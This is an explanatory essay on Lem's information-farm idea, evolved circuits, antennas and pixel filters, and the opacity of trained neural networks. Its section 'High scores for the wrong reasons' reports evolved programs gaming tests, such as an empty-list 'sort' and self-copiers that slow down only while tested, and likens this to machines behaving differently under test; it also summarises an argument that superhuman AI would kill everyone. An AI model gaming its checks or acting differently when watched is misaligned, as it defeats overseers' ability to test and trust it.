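Lem dropped the first edition's ninth chapter, on art and technology, from later editions after Kołakowski criticized it severely, but he kept the information farm. He added an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", to the 1984 edition and published another, "Thirty Years Later", in a popular science magazine in 1991. The second deals largely with futurology and virtual reality, and continues his quarrel with Kołakowski. Brown notes that Lem also used it to lament that so few people had noticed the book.

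Lem told Csicsery-Ronay in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986) that he had been "quite a bit off when it came to details" but had judged the main movements of civilization rather well, citing genetic engineering and computer science. He also compared writing fiction to trying to jump as far as possible without thinking about theories of jumping, which suggests that he still sympathized with the man at the ditch.

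In the same interview he said that the results of physics were beginning to exceed what people can grasp, and gave the "flavours" of quarks as an example. Physicists can still test theories about quarks and argue about which ones matter, because they reached these theories gradually and each generation of students learned the new terms from people who already used them. If an information farm advanced without people following its work, nobody would be able to teach its terms. This is a better reason for Lem's fear of detachment than the strangeness of the results.

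Lem seems never to have withdrawn the proposal. He came closest to revising it in the long note, which he may have written after 1964. In it he still wants the farm, but only with "intelligent beings" actively controlling what it selects.

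## Evolved circuits, antennas and programs since the 1990s

Programmers used computers to develop the breeding methods that Lem's farm lacked. In 1958, Richard Friedberg at IBM tried to improve short programs by changing their instructions at random, with poor results. In 1966, Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described how to evolve simple machines that predict the next symbol in a sequence, which is close to what Lem wanted from his carriers. In his 1975 book, John Holland made recombination central, with two parents each contributing part of the offspring.

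### Breeding strings of digits

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually chosen at random, each written as a string of symbols called its genotype. The computer builds or simulates the device that each string describes and scores it with a fitness function. It discards the strings with low scores and produces the next generation from the rest through copying, recombination and mutation, which here means a random change to a few symbols. It then repeats the cycle with the new generation.

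Suppose a regulator has eight switches and works best with all of them up, which we write as 1. The score is the number of switches in the right position. The computer gets only this total for each setting it tries, with no hint about which switches are right. The first two generations of a population of four might look like this:

| Generation | String | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101011 | random (A) | 5 |
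| 1 | 11010100 | random (B) | 4 |
| 1 | 00100110 | random (C) | 3 |
| 1 | 10000001 | random (D) | 2 |
| 2 | 01101011 | A, unchanged | 5 |
| 2 | 11111011 | first half of B, second half of A, third digit flipped | 7 |
| 2 | 01100101 | first half of A, second half of B, last digit flipped | 4 |
| 2 | 01100011 | A, fifth digit flipped | 4 |

C and D leave no descendants. Two of the three new strings are worse than A, but the third has seven switches right. If the computer keeps that one and makes three copies of it in each generation, flipping one random digit in each, it should reach the maximum in about three more generations.

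The search depends on partial credit. If the operator of the steel mill with 20 switches learns each day how many are right, flips one at random, and flips it back if that number falls, the search takes about two months instead of 1,400 years.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, reported an experiment at the University of Sussex that came much closer to Lem's black box. He used a 100-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose user loads a string of bits to set what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. The corner's 1,800 bits allow about 10^542 configurations.

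Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out a steady five volts for one and zero volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal against a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and allowed no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes a signal on in a few billionths of a second, while the cycles to be timed last about a hundred thousand times as long.

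Thompson started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the best expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. The computer recombined parents with a probability of 0.7, and each string received 2.7 mutations on average. Testing a string took five seconds, and the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

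Thompson needed some trial and error to get the scoring right. His earlier experiments failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no partial credit. Circuits that simply connected the input to the output also earned a small score through a quirk of the measurement. The population would have got stuck on these circuits, so he adjusted the formula to give them zero.

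The best circuit in the first generation put out five volts whatever the input, and its score was due to noise. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. At generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would seem absurd to a digital designer. The manufacturer meant the cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but they consist of transistors, which can also take values in between, and the scoring did not penalize this. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

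To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and released any that made the circuit perform worse when held. Only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant impaired the circuit, in one case severely. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the piece of silicon it ran on. During the run, the chip's casing had stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. He then loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The best string lost about 7 percent of its score there, but another came within 0.1 percent of perfect. A hundred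 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on other chips of the same model.

Conventional designers avoid this problem by relying only on properties that all chips of the same model share. Thompson had tested his candidates on one patch of silicon, so his tests did not penalize those that exploited its peculiarities. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips, from separate batches and at different temperatures and voltages. This might well produce a sturdier circuit, but it would not guard against a condition that nobody had thought to vary.

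### Looking inside the chip

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit did it. They began by drawing it as a logic diagram with three parts. According to the diagram, when the input goes high, the feedback loops in the first two parts come to rest within 20 nanoseconds, while the third holds the output steady. Nothing more happens until the input drops. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly indicates whether the input was high for 50 microseconds or 500, so the circuit had somehow timed an interval during which it was inactive.

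They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level while the input was high. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also configured two spare cells to detect pulses too short to show up at the pin, and found none. They simulated the circuit on a computer and built a copy out of separate small chips. Neither version distinguished the tones, so the timing must have depended on something peculiar to the original chip. Finally, they traced the run back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. It oscillated at one of two rates after each pulse, depending on how long the pulse had lasted.

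This ancestor helped them explain most of the final circuit. The circuit's first part restarts in a slightly different state after a long pulse than after a short one, so it oscillates differently. The other two parts convert the difference into a steady high or low output, and the two men could reproduce this conversion in simulation. The puzzling unconnected cells lie on or next to the signal path between the parts and alter the signals' delays by tiny amounts.

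They could not determine what stored the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden activity and the chip's own heating, and guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged. A few years later, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* still described this as only a possible explanation.

Only a small physical effect in one component of the circuit remained unexplained, so people exaggerate when they cite it, as they often do, as a circuit that nobody understands. It does support Lem's claim that a builder need not know how a machine works. Thompson notes that the run took none of his time, because he was busy with another project, whereas explaining the result took two specialists a long series of experiments. The circuit gives little support to the stronger claim that nobody can know how it works, because nobody has identified any obstacle in principle to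 measuring the unexplained effect.

Even an incomplete explanation of the circuit was useful. A five-second test cannot show whether a circuit will start to malfunction after a month, and much longer tests would have made evolution impractically slow. Because nearly everything in this circuit returns to the same state whenever the input goes high, Thompson and Layzell could conclude, without a month-long trial, that such a late malfunction was very unlikely.

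### A radio that nobody asked for

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in any arrangement through programmable switches. He tried to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, using ten transistors and no capacitors. The first runs failed because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within one percent of the target frequency.

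Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell explain that these were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals held steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement took, long enough for a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had listed the tracks as components or radio waves as an input.

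Bird and Layzell regard this as only the second device, after Pask's ear, to have built its own sensor in the way organisms do. To exclude mains hum, which casts doubt on the ear, Layzell's formula gave credit for matching the frequency only if the signal was above 60 hertz.

The radio also partly answers the objection that Lem's medieval farm would have had no radio receiver. It seems that selection in a physical apparatus can sometimes make a receiver from whatever materials are at hand. That is impossible in a simulation, where the programmer has to decide beforehand which influences exist. But Layzell's receiver gathered no information that its owners wanted about the world outside the laboratory.

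Even some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. If Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the oscillators' frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to earth, and failed without it.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects dozens of stories like that of the radio from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated animals and scored them by how fast they moved. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly produced a high speed. Sims stopped this by letting every animal settle on the ground before he measured its speed.

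Evolved programs can also pass a test without doing the intended task. GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software by altering it until it passes a set of tests. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly, using tests that checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

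The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off but later began to climb again. The test always supplied particular inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied elsewhere. Ofria changed the test to supply the same varied inputs as the main environment. Programs then appeared that copied fast only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

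The programs that survived and multiplied in Ofria's experiment happened to be slow during the test and fast afterwards, though none intended to deceive anyone. The Pentagon's tests of Lem's Golem have the same weakness, because a machine can behave differently during a test than after it, even if it isn't intelligent.

These cases complicate Lem's comparison with the gardener, who judges a tree by its apples. The empty list and the radio scored well on the only measure the experimenters had written down. Layzell discovered the radio by connecting an oscilloscope to high-scoring circuits. Someone who never inspects the circuit or program may still notice a falling animal or an empty list, because the failure is visible in the result. A circuit that works only because there is a computer in the room is much harder to notice until someone removes the computer.

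### An antenna for three satellites

In 2006 machine-evolved antennas had to work in space, where no one could adjust them. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved them for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, in which three satellites, each about half a metre across, measured the Sun's effects on the Earth's magnetic field. Each wire antenna had to fit into a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide and work at two frequencies. It also had to radiate at least as strongly, at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from vertical, as an ideal antenna that spreads its power equally in all directions.

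The genotype was a short program with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how well the resulting antenna would radiate. The team first evolved antennas with four identical arms, and one of these was in testing when NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The satellites now also had to send some signal straight up, which a symmetrical four-armed antenna cannot do, whatever the shape of its arms. The team therefore switched to a single unbranched wire.

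They also changed the score, which was a product of three penalties. These were for a poor match to the electrical supply, a weak signal, and an uneven pattern around the satellite, which would spin 40 times a minute. For signal strength, they added up the shortfall in each direction and tripled any part of it below a lower limit, so a poor antenna could still score better than a worse one.

The winning antenna looks like a bent paper clip. The team evolved and built it within a month of the change of orbit, and it met the requirements in a test chamber. The satellites carried it into orbit on 22 March 2006. On a model of the satellite, two conventional helical antennas achieved an efficiency of 38 percent, one helical and one evolved antenna together achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. Linden and colleagues estimate that the evolved antenna took about three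 person-months of work, compared with five for the helical one.

The antenna is good evidence for Lem's claim that selection works without a plan, as long as "plan" means a drawing of the result. Nobody drew the bends, and the team thought an expert would have been unlikely to. But the team did plan how designs would be scored and which kinds of shape to consider, and they knew enough theory to see that symmetric shapes would no longer work. Their simulator was based on equations that physicists have trusted since the nineteenth century.

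The physics of a bent wire is well understood, so an engineer can straighten one bend in the simulator and calculate how the signal changes in every direction. A designer can say what the number of turns in a helix is for, but the bends in the evolved wire have no separate purposes, because each one changes the effect of the others. The engineer can therefore predict what this antenna will do without having learned a rule for designing the next one.

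The same thing happens when people evolve software. John Koza's genetic programming, which became popular in the early 1990s, breeds whole programs, which tend to fill up with instructions that have no effect. A program that should compute 2*n* + 1 may come out as a much longer version of *n* + *n* + 1 + (*n* − *n*). Lem's farm would have accumulated harmless variables in the same way. Programmers usually deal with this by deducting points for length, which also makes the winning programs easier to read.

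### Chips made of pixels

Engineers still do much of wireless chip design by hand, choosing familiar metal shapes, such as loops and strips, and adjusting their dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts from the performance it wants and has a computer work backwards to a layout. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) reports that the resulting designs defy intuition but outperform traditional chips, and that the method has received a grant of nearly $10 million for further development. According to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, the method reduces weeks of skilled work to hours.

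In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta describes the designs much as Lem might have: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026), Zhou, Bannister and colleagues in Sweden and Britain tested how far this is true of a similar device, a filter meant to let low frequencies through and block high ones. They divided a small square of circuit board into 13 rows of 13 pixels, each with or without metal, which allows 2^169 layouts, or about 7 × 10^50.

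Simulating each candidate in full would have been slow, so the researchers first simulated 100,000 random layouts, then rotated and mirrored them to get 400,000 examples. They used these examples to train a neural network, a program with adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. The trained network could predict a layout's electrical behaviour almost instantly, with an average error of 3.2 percent. An evolutionary algorithm then bred layouts, scoring them by the network's predictions. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis, combines the two techniques in much the same way. Engineers can catch the network's errors by simulating the winning layout in full before building it.

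The finished filter, which looks like a crossword, lets through more than 90 percent of the power up to 7 gigahertz and less than one percent above 9.5. Zhou and colleagues mapped its electric field at intervals of half a pixel, using a probe that barely disturbs the circuit. The probe is made mostly of glass and contains a crystal that changes the polarization of light in an electric field.

At low frequencies, the field followed an unbroken path of metal from the input to the output, much as in an ordinary strip of conductor. A one-pixel gap runs beside the path, with isolated pieces of metal beyond it, and the team thinks these may slow the wave down. Near the cutoff, standing waves appeared, like those in a familiar type of filter made of parallel strips. At higher frequencies, the field stayed close to the input, and little power reached the output.

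So the crossword contains something like a conventional filter, though nobody gave the computer a description of one. The explanation is tentative, and the team says only that the patterns "somewhat correspond" to the familiar ones. A stricter test would be to fill in part of the gap, predict how the cutoff should move, and measure it. Still, one set of measurements revealed a good deal about a kind of device that supposedly nobody can understand. Sengupta's remark may be true of someone who only looks at the layout, but neither it nor Lem's "no one can know" accounts for what people can find out with instruments.

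These devices also seem less delicate than Thompson's chip. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that microwave parts designed backwards from the desired performance keep working well despite small variations in manufacture. A search that scores layouts by simulation cannot exploit the flaws in a particular piece of metal, because the simulation does not include them.

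Machines can design circuits with a conventional structure. Liang and Nagulu (2026), in *TACS-RF*, had a language model operate standard engineering software to design a transmitter for frequencies of 240 to 251 gigahertz. They gave it earlier published designs and a written guide that required a human designer's approval at three points. The resulting transmitter is a chain of an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler and an antenna, so an engineer can say what each block is for. The work took less than a week, compared with two or three months by hand. In simulation, the transmitter produces 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts from a supply of 0.36 watts. One of the published designs produces 3.5 to 5.2 milliwatts from 0.38 watts.

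Much of the difficulty of understanding Thompson's chip or a pixel filter therefore comes from the freedom its makers gave the search. Beer, who avoided electronics to preserve such freedom, would have defended it. Someone could measure how much performance is lost by keeping a design readable only by giving both methods the same specification and building the best design from each.

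## Trained neural networks and the argument from opacity

The neural network that Zhou and colleagues used to predict how a pattern of pixels would behave is smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT and its rivals, but of the same general kind. Such a network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after an adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. People decide how many units there are and how they connect. The largest networks have many billions of weights. A computer sets them by starting with random values and adjusting them during training.

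### A network that learns the price of apples

Suppose a greengrocer charges £3 a kilo for apples, and a tiny network has to learn to predict the bill. It has two units in a row. The first multiplies the number of kilos, *x*, by a weight *w*₁, and the second multiplies the result by a weight *w*₂, so the prediction is

*p* = *w*₁*w*₂*x*.

Training starts with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2. For one kilo the network predicts £2. The bill, *b*, is £3, and squaring the difference gives an error *E* of 1. The computer then works out the gradient, which says how fast the error changes as each weight changes:

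∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 2(*p* − *b*)*w*₂*x* = 2 × (−1) × 2 × 1 = −4

∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = 2(*p* − *b*)*w*₁*x* = 2 × (−1) × 1 × 1 = −2

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising *w*₁ reduces it twice as fast. The computer multiplies each slope by a small number (0.05 here) and subtracts the result from the weight, which adds 0.2 to *w*₁ and 0.1 to *w*₂. It then makes a new prediction and repeats the process.

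| Steps taken | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Prediction for 1 kg | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | £2.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 2.100 | £2.52 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 1.301 | 2.158 | £2.81 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 1.343 | 2.183 | £2.93 | 0.005 |

The weights settle near 1.37 and 2.20, whose product is 3, and the network then calculates the correct bill for any quantity of apples.

The slope for *w*₁ contains *w*₂, because the first weight affects the prediction only through the second. In a network with many layers, the computer therefore starts at the output and works backwards, reusing what it has already calculated. This procedure, backpropagation, finds the slopes for all the weights with only a few times the computation needed for a single prediction.

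A language model learns in the same way from text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the error is large if it gave a low probability to the word that came next. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares the weights to shower knobs that the computer turns a little after each error. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

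### Breeding and gradient descent

A breeder would change both weights of the apple network at random and keep the changes if the prediction improved. For example, lowering *w*₁ to 0.99 and raising *w*₂ to 2.03 moves the prediction from £2.00 to £2.01, so the breeder keeps both changes, although the first alone would have made the prediction worse. Gradient descent avoids this mistake because it has a separate slope for each weight. Its advantage grows with the size of the network. With a billion weights, a small random change typically shifts the error about 40,000 times less than an equally large change straight down the slope, and half the time it increases the error.

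The two methods are nevertheless related. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network whose weights all mutate at once, each by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. The network always keeps a mutation that lowers its error *U*. It keeps one that raises the error by Δ*U* with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), where a large *β* makes the test strict. They proved that if the mutations are very small, the weights *w* drift on average according to

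d*w*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2) ∇*U*,

where *t* counts the mutations tried and ∇*U* is the gradient. This is gradient descent with some random jitter added. Mutations that point partly downhill survive slightly more often than their mirror images, while their sideways parts cancel out over many trials. The proof does not cover recombination, or mutations that change how the units connect.

Blind variation can therefore descend a slope that nobody has calculated, though slowly. This is useful when the slope cannot be calculated. Thompson could not have used gradient descent on his chip, because its score came from a measured voltage, not a formula.

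Until recently almost everyone thought breeding was hopeless for large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on seven existing models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. The task was a number puzzle, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50). In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to every weight of every copy, and scored the copies on the puzzles. They then discarded the copies and shifted the original by the average of all 30 sets of noise, counting the noise from high-scoring copies positively and that from low-scoring ones negatively. One model with three billion weights solved 10 percent of the puzzles before this training and 60.5 percent after it. The best of the usual gradient methods brought it to 32.5 percent. Breeding also did better than those methods on the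 other six models.

Gradient descent had already taught these models language and arithmetic, so breeding did only the last part of the training. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), breeding a language model from scratch requires far larger populations. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes breeding as competitive with the usual methods for further training in mathematics, and easier to spread over many computers. In either case, the developers specify a procedure and a way of scoring the results, and find out afterwards what they have made.

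### What it means to call a network opaque

The worry about this is an argument in four steps:

1. A network's makers choose the training procedure, the data and the layout of the units, but training sets the weights.
2. Knowing all of these, including the weights, does not tell anyone why the network gives a particular answer.
3. People who do not know why a network gives its answers cannot tell how it will behave in situations they have not tested.
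4. It is therefore unsafe to rely on the network where mistakes are costly.

Few people dispute that training sets the weights, and the procedure is well known. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often write their own backpropagation program. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the course of training may also be opaque, since someone can know the rule for changing the weights without knowing why it leads to these particular weights. Most of the philosophical discussion, however, concerns what it would take to know why a finished network gives an answer.

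Discussions of opacity usually start with a definition from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because no one could examine every step of the computation.

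In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that it is unclear what counts as an element. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the atmosphere in each year, a scientist can know them all. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Other philosophers have proposed calling a process opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is too narrow as well, and proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

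Checking a neural network's arithmetic by hand would not explain its output. A network with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A person doing one a second would need about 6,300 years. (Lem remarked on the same problem in biology, where a bacterium divides hundreds of times while someone reads its full chemical text.) But nobody doubts the computer's arithmetic, and after 6,300 years the person would still not know why the network produced that word. Beisbart's definition fits this case better. It also makes opacity a matter of degree, and so something that research can reduce.

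Opacity can also have causes unrelated to training. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at large scale. A bank may refuse to show a rejected loan applicant the program used to make the decision. If a court orders the bank to hand it over, the applicant may be unable to read it. If the applicant hires an expert, the expert may find ten million weights and still not understand the decision. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses technical illiteracy, but even the bank's own engineers may not understand how the program reached its decision.

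Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three ways a program can be transparent to someone. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the general rules the program follows, structural transparency means knowing how its code carries out those rules, and run transparency means knowing what happened when it ran on a particular machine with particular data. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies her scheme to neural networks and finds them opaque in both rules and structure, because nobody knows which rules training has produced or how the weights embody them. Their individual runs are unusually easy to observe, since the owner can repeat a calculation and record every number in it. Thompson and Layzell had the opposite problem with their chip. They could draw its logic diagram but could not observe what stored the length of a pulse.

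### Why readable weights are not an explanation

Even the apple network's weights are a little misleading. They ended near 1.37 and 2.20, but if their starting values had been swapped, they would have ended near 2.20 and 1.37. Starting from −1 and −2 would have made both negative. All three networks give the same bill for every quantity of apples. Only the product of the two weights represents the price of £3, so 1.37 has no meaning on its own.

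With two weights it is easy to notice the product. With billions there are far more combinations to consider, and units can share their work in a more confusing way. Suppose two units have to record which of three topics a text is about:

| Topic | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit represents a single topic. The first unit's value falls for both bridges and taxes, and the second's stays at zero for apples. Yet a later unit can detect bridges by adding −0.5 times the first number to 0.87 times the second. The result is about 1 for bridges and −0.5 for either of the other topics, and setting negative totals to zero removes the false readings. If a text is about apples and bridges, the detectors for both give about 0.5, which is still usable. If it is about all three topics, the numbers cancel and every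 detector gives zero. The arrangement therefore saves space as long as texts cover only a few of the possible topics, as most do.

A layer of several thousand units can represent far more topics than it has units, with each topic stored as a pattern spread across many of them. Researchers call this superposition. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that when his colleagues looked at single units in language models, a few had a clear meaning, but most were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

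Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado later wrote about networks whose internal features match no familiar concept, and asked whether some might be permanently unknowable. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses this under the heading "representational opacity". Lem expected the same of theories that machines would produce, and doubted that shortening them would help. He retells a story in which a sage brings a king all knowledge on a herd of camels, then in a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally in a few large books that a slave can carry, which are still too complicated for the king.

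### Grown or built

Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He explains that when a video game character says a line, somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarizes a document, nobody can say precisely why it used particular words. He compares training to growing a plant on a trellis. The gardener chooses the species, water and light, and the plant grows by itself. The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that someone can water a tomato plant and weed around it without any idea how it works.

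Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the idea in a much gloomier argument. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", and Lawfare describes this feature of AI as one of the core dangers they see. They conclude that a superhuman intelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Opacity means that the makers cannot rule out dangerous behaviour by inspecting the machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to show that such behaviour is likely.

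*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies the book, compares a trained network with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It says that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in the program and roughly predicted the effect of changing one. The page also says that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told British and American officials in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opacity. Researchers who worked on the problem protested, and a partner at the firm later admitted that the statement was untrue.

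Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It quickly explains how people can make something they do not understand, but not what they fail to understand. Developers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but often not why it becomes able to do other things or which parts of it are responsible. He imagines engineers training a machine of cogs and levers to give off particular patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it has learned to drive.

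Amodei also calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, an exaggeration much like Lem's about the black box. A post on Crooked Timber (2026) makes a similar objection from the history of ideas. People long used the word "sympathy" for processes when they could see the beginning and end but not the middle.

The metaphor is also misleading because a tomato seed already contains the instructions for a tomato plant, which natural selection accumulated over ages, while a network's random starting weights contain nothing about apples or English. The network learns everything through its errors in training. Training therefore resembles breeding tomatoes more than growing one, and Lem's word *hodowla*, which covers both, suits it better than "grown". Researchers can also read the state of every unit in a network, copy the network perfectly, and rerun a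 past computation with one unit switched off. Biologists can't do this with a tomato plant, although so far they understand tomatoes better than researchers understand networks.

### Programs that people wrote

Long before anyone trained large networks, some computer scientists thought that software had become incomprehensible. An essay in Eurozine, first published in German as *50 Jahre Black Box* in Merkur (2017), traces the complaint back several decades. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to incomprehensible programs. He wrote that teams built these programs over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs were in use. In the 1980s he gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy that he thought nobody could fully grasp. It had about 10,000 lines of code,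 about a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013.

Marvin Minsky had gone further in 1967. Programmers have to get their spelling and punctuation exactly right, he said, but this does not mean that they know exactly what the program will do. When several people write a program together, it no longer makes sense to say that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn't any one programmer." In 1960, Norbert Wiener worried about speed. People might eventually be able to understand any machine, but it might already have done the damage by the time they did.

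The usual reply is that someone once understood each part of these programs, and that good engineering can preserve this understanding. *Grounds for trust* (2019) quotes the philosopher Julian Newman, who holds that well-designed software is not opaque because programmers divide it into modules that they can check and repair separately. A new programmer can read the line in Globus that calculates, say, the price of oil and work out what it does, but a trained network may have no corresponding part, and if it does, nobody has ever understood it.

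This is a real difference, but it concerns the parts more than the whole. Every line of Globus could be readable and the program could still surprise everyone, because the surprises come from interactions. A trained network is hard to understand both in its parts and as a whole. The difference becomes obvious when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky describes applauding when researchers at the laboratory Transluce traced a language model's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 partly to its associations with dates and Bible verses. They corrected the answer by suppressing those associations. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

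Weizenbaum feared that systems nobody understood would become immune to change, since any substantial alteration might ruin them. Trained networks have one advantage over such systems, which is that their owners can alter them without understanding them, by training them on new examples. The owners then have to test the whole network again, because they do not know what else has changed.

### The asthma patients

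In medicine, there has been dispute over whether any of this matters in practice. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued that doctors should judge opaque systems by their proven accuracy in their intended use. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, and a plausible mechanism can mislead them. Around 1990, American researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The reasoning seemed sound and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo.

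In the same year the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model would do. She objected to programs that explain other programs afterwards, because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the original and could replace it, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong. In an example from the Eurozine essay, one system identifies birds in photographs, and a second adds that a bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch and crown. This explanation describes the bird but not how the first system recognized it.

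Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. American courts have used a secret commercial program, COMPAS, to predict who will reoffend. Her group found a simple rule that did about as well on the same records. It predicts another arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. Her evidence is strongest for data like these, which fit into a table with meaningful columns, and nobody has a readable rule that does what a chatbot does.

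Both sides have to account for a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a different program, which produced readable rules, had generated one that rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die of pneumonia. This pattern was in the records because hospitals tended to send such patients straight to intensive care. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern but could not easily check, so they decided not to use it on patients.

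Suppose that 20 percent of asthma patients would die if sent home, but only 5 percent die when treated in intensive care, while 10 percent of other patients die. A model that rates asthma as a good sign is right about the records, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would confirm this. If doctors followed its advice and sent asthma patients home, four times as many of them would die. London could fairly answer that the model was not intended for predicting deaths under existing care, and that a trial of its advice would have revealed the problem. But the trial would have revealed it only after patients died, and a doctor who read the rule could have objected before then.

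Caruana and colleagues also trained a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with, and it made the same mistake of counting asthma as a good sign. Because the model was readable, they could see the mistake and remove it. But they recognized it as a mistake only because they knew about asthma, and they would probably have missed a false pattern that looked medically plausible.

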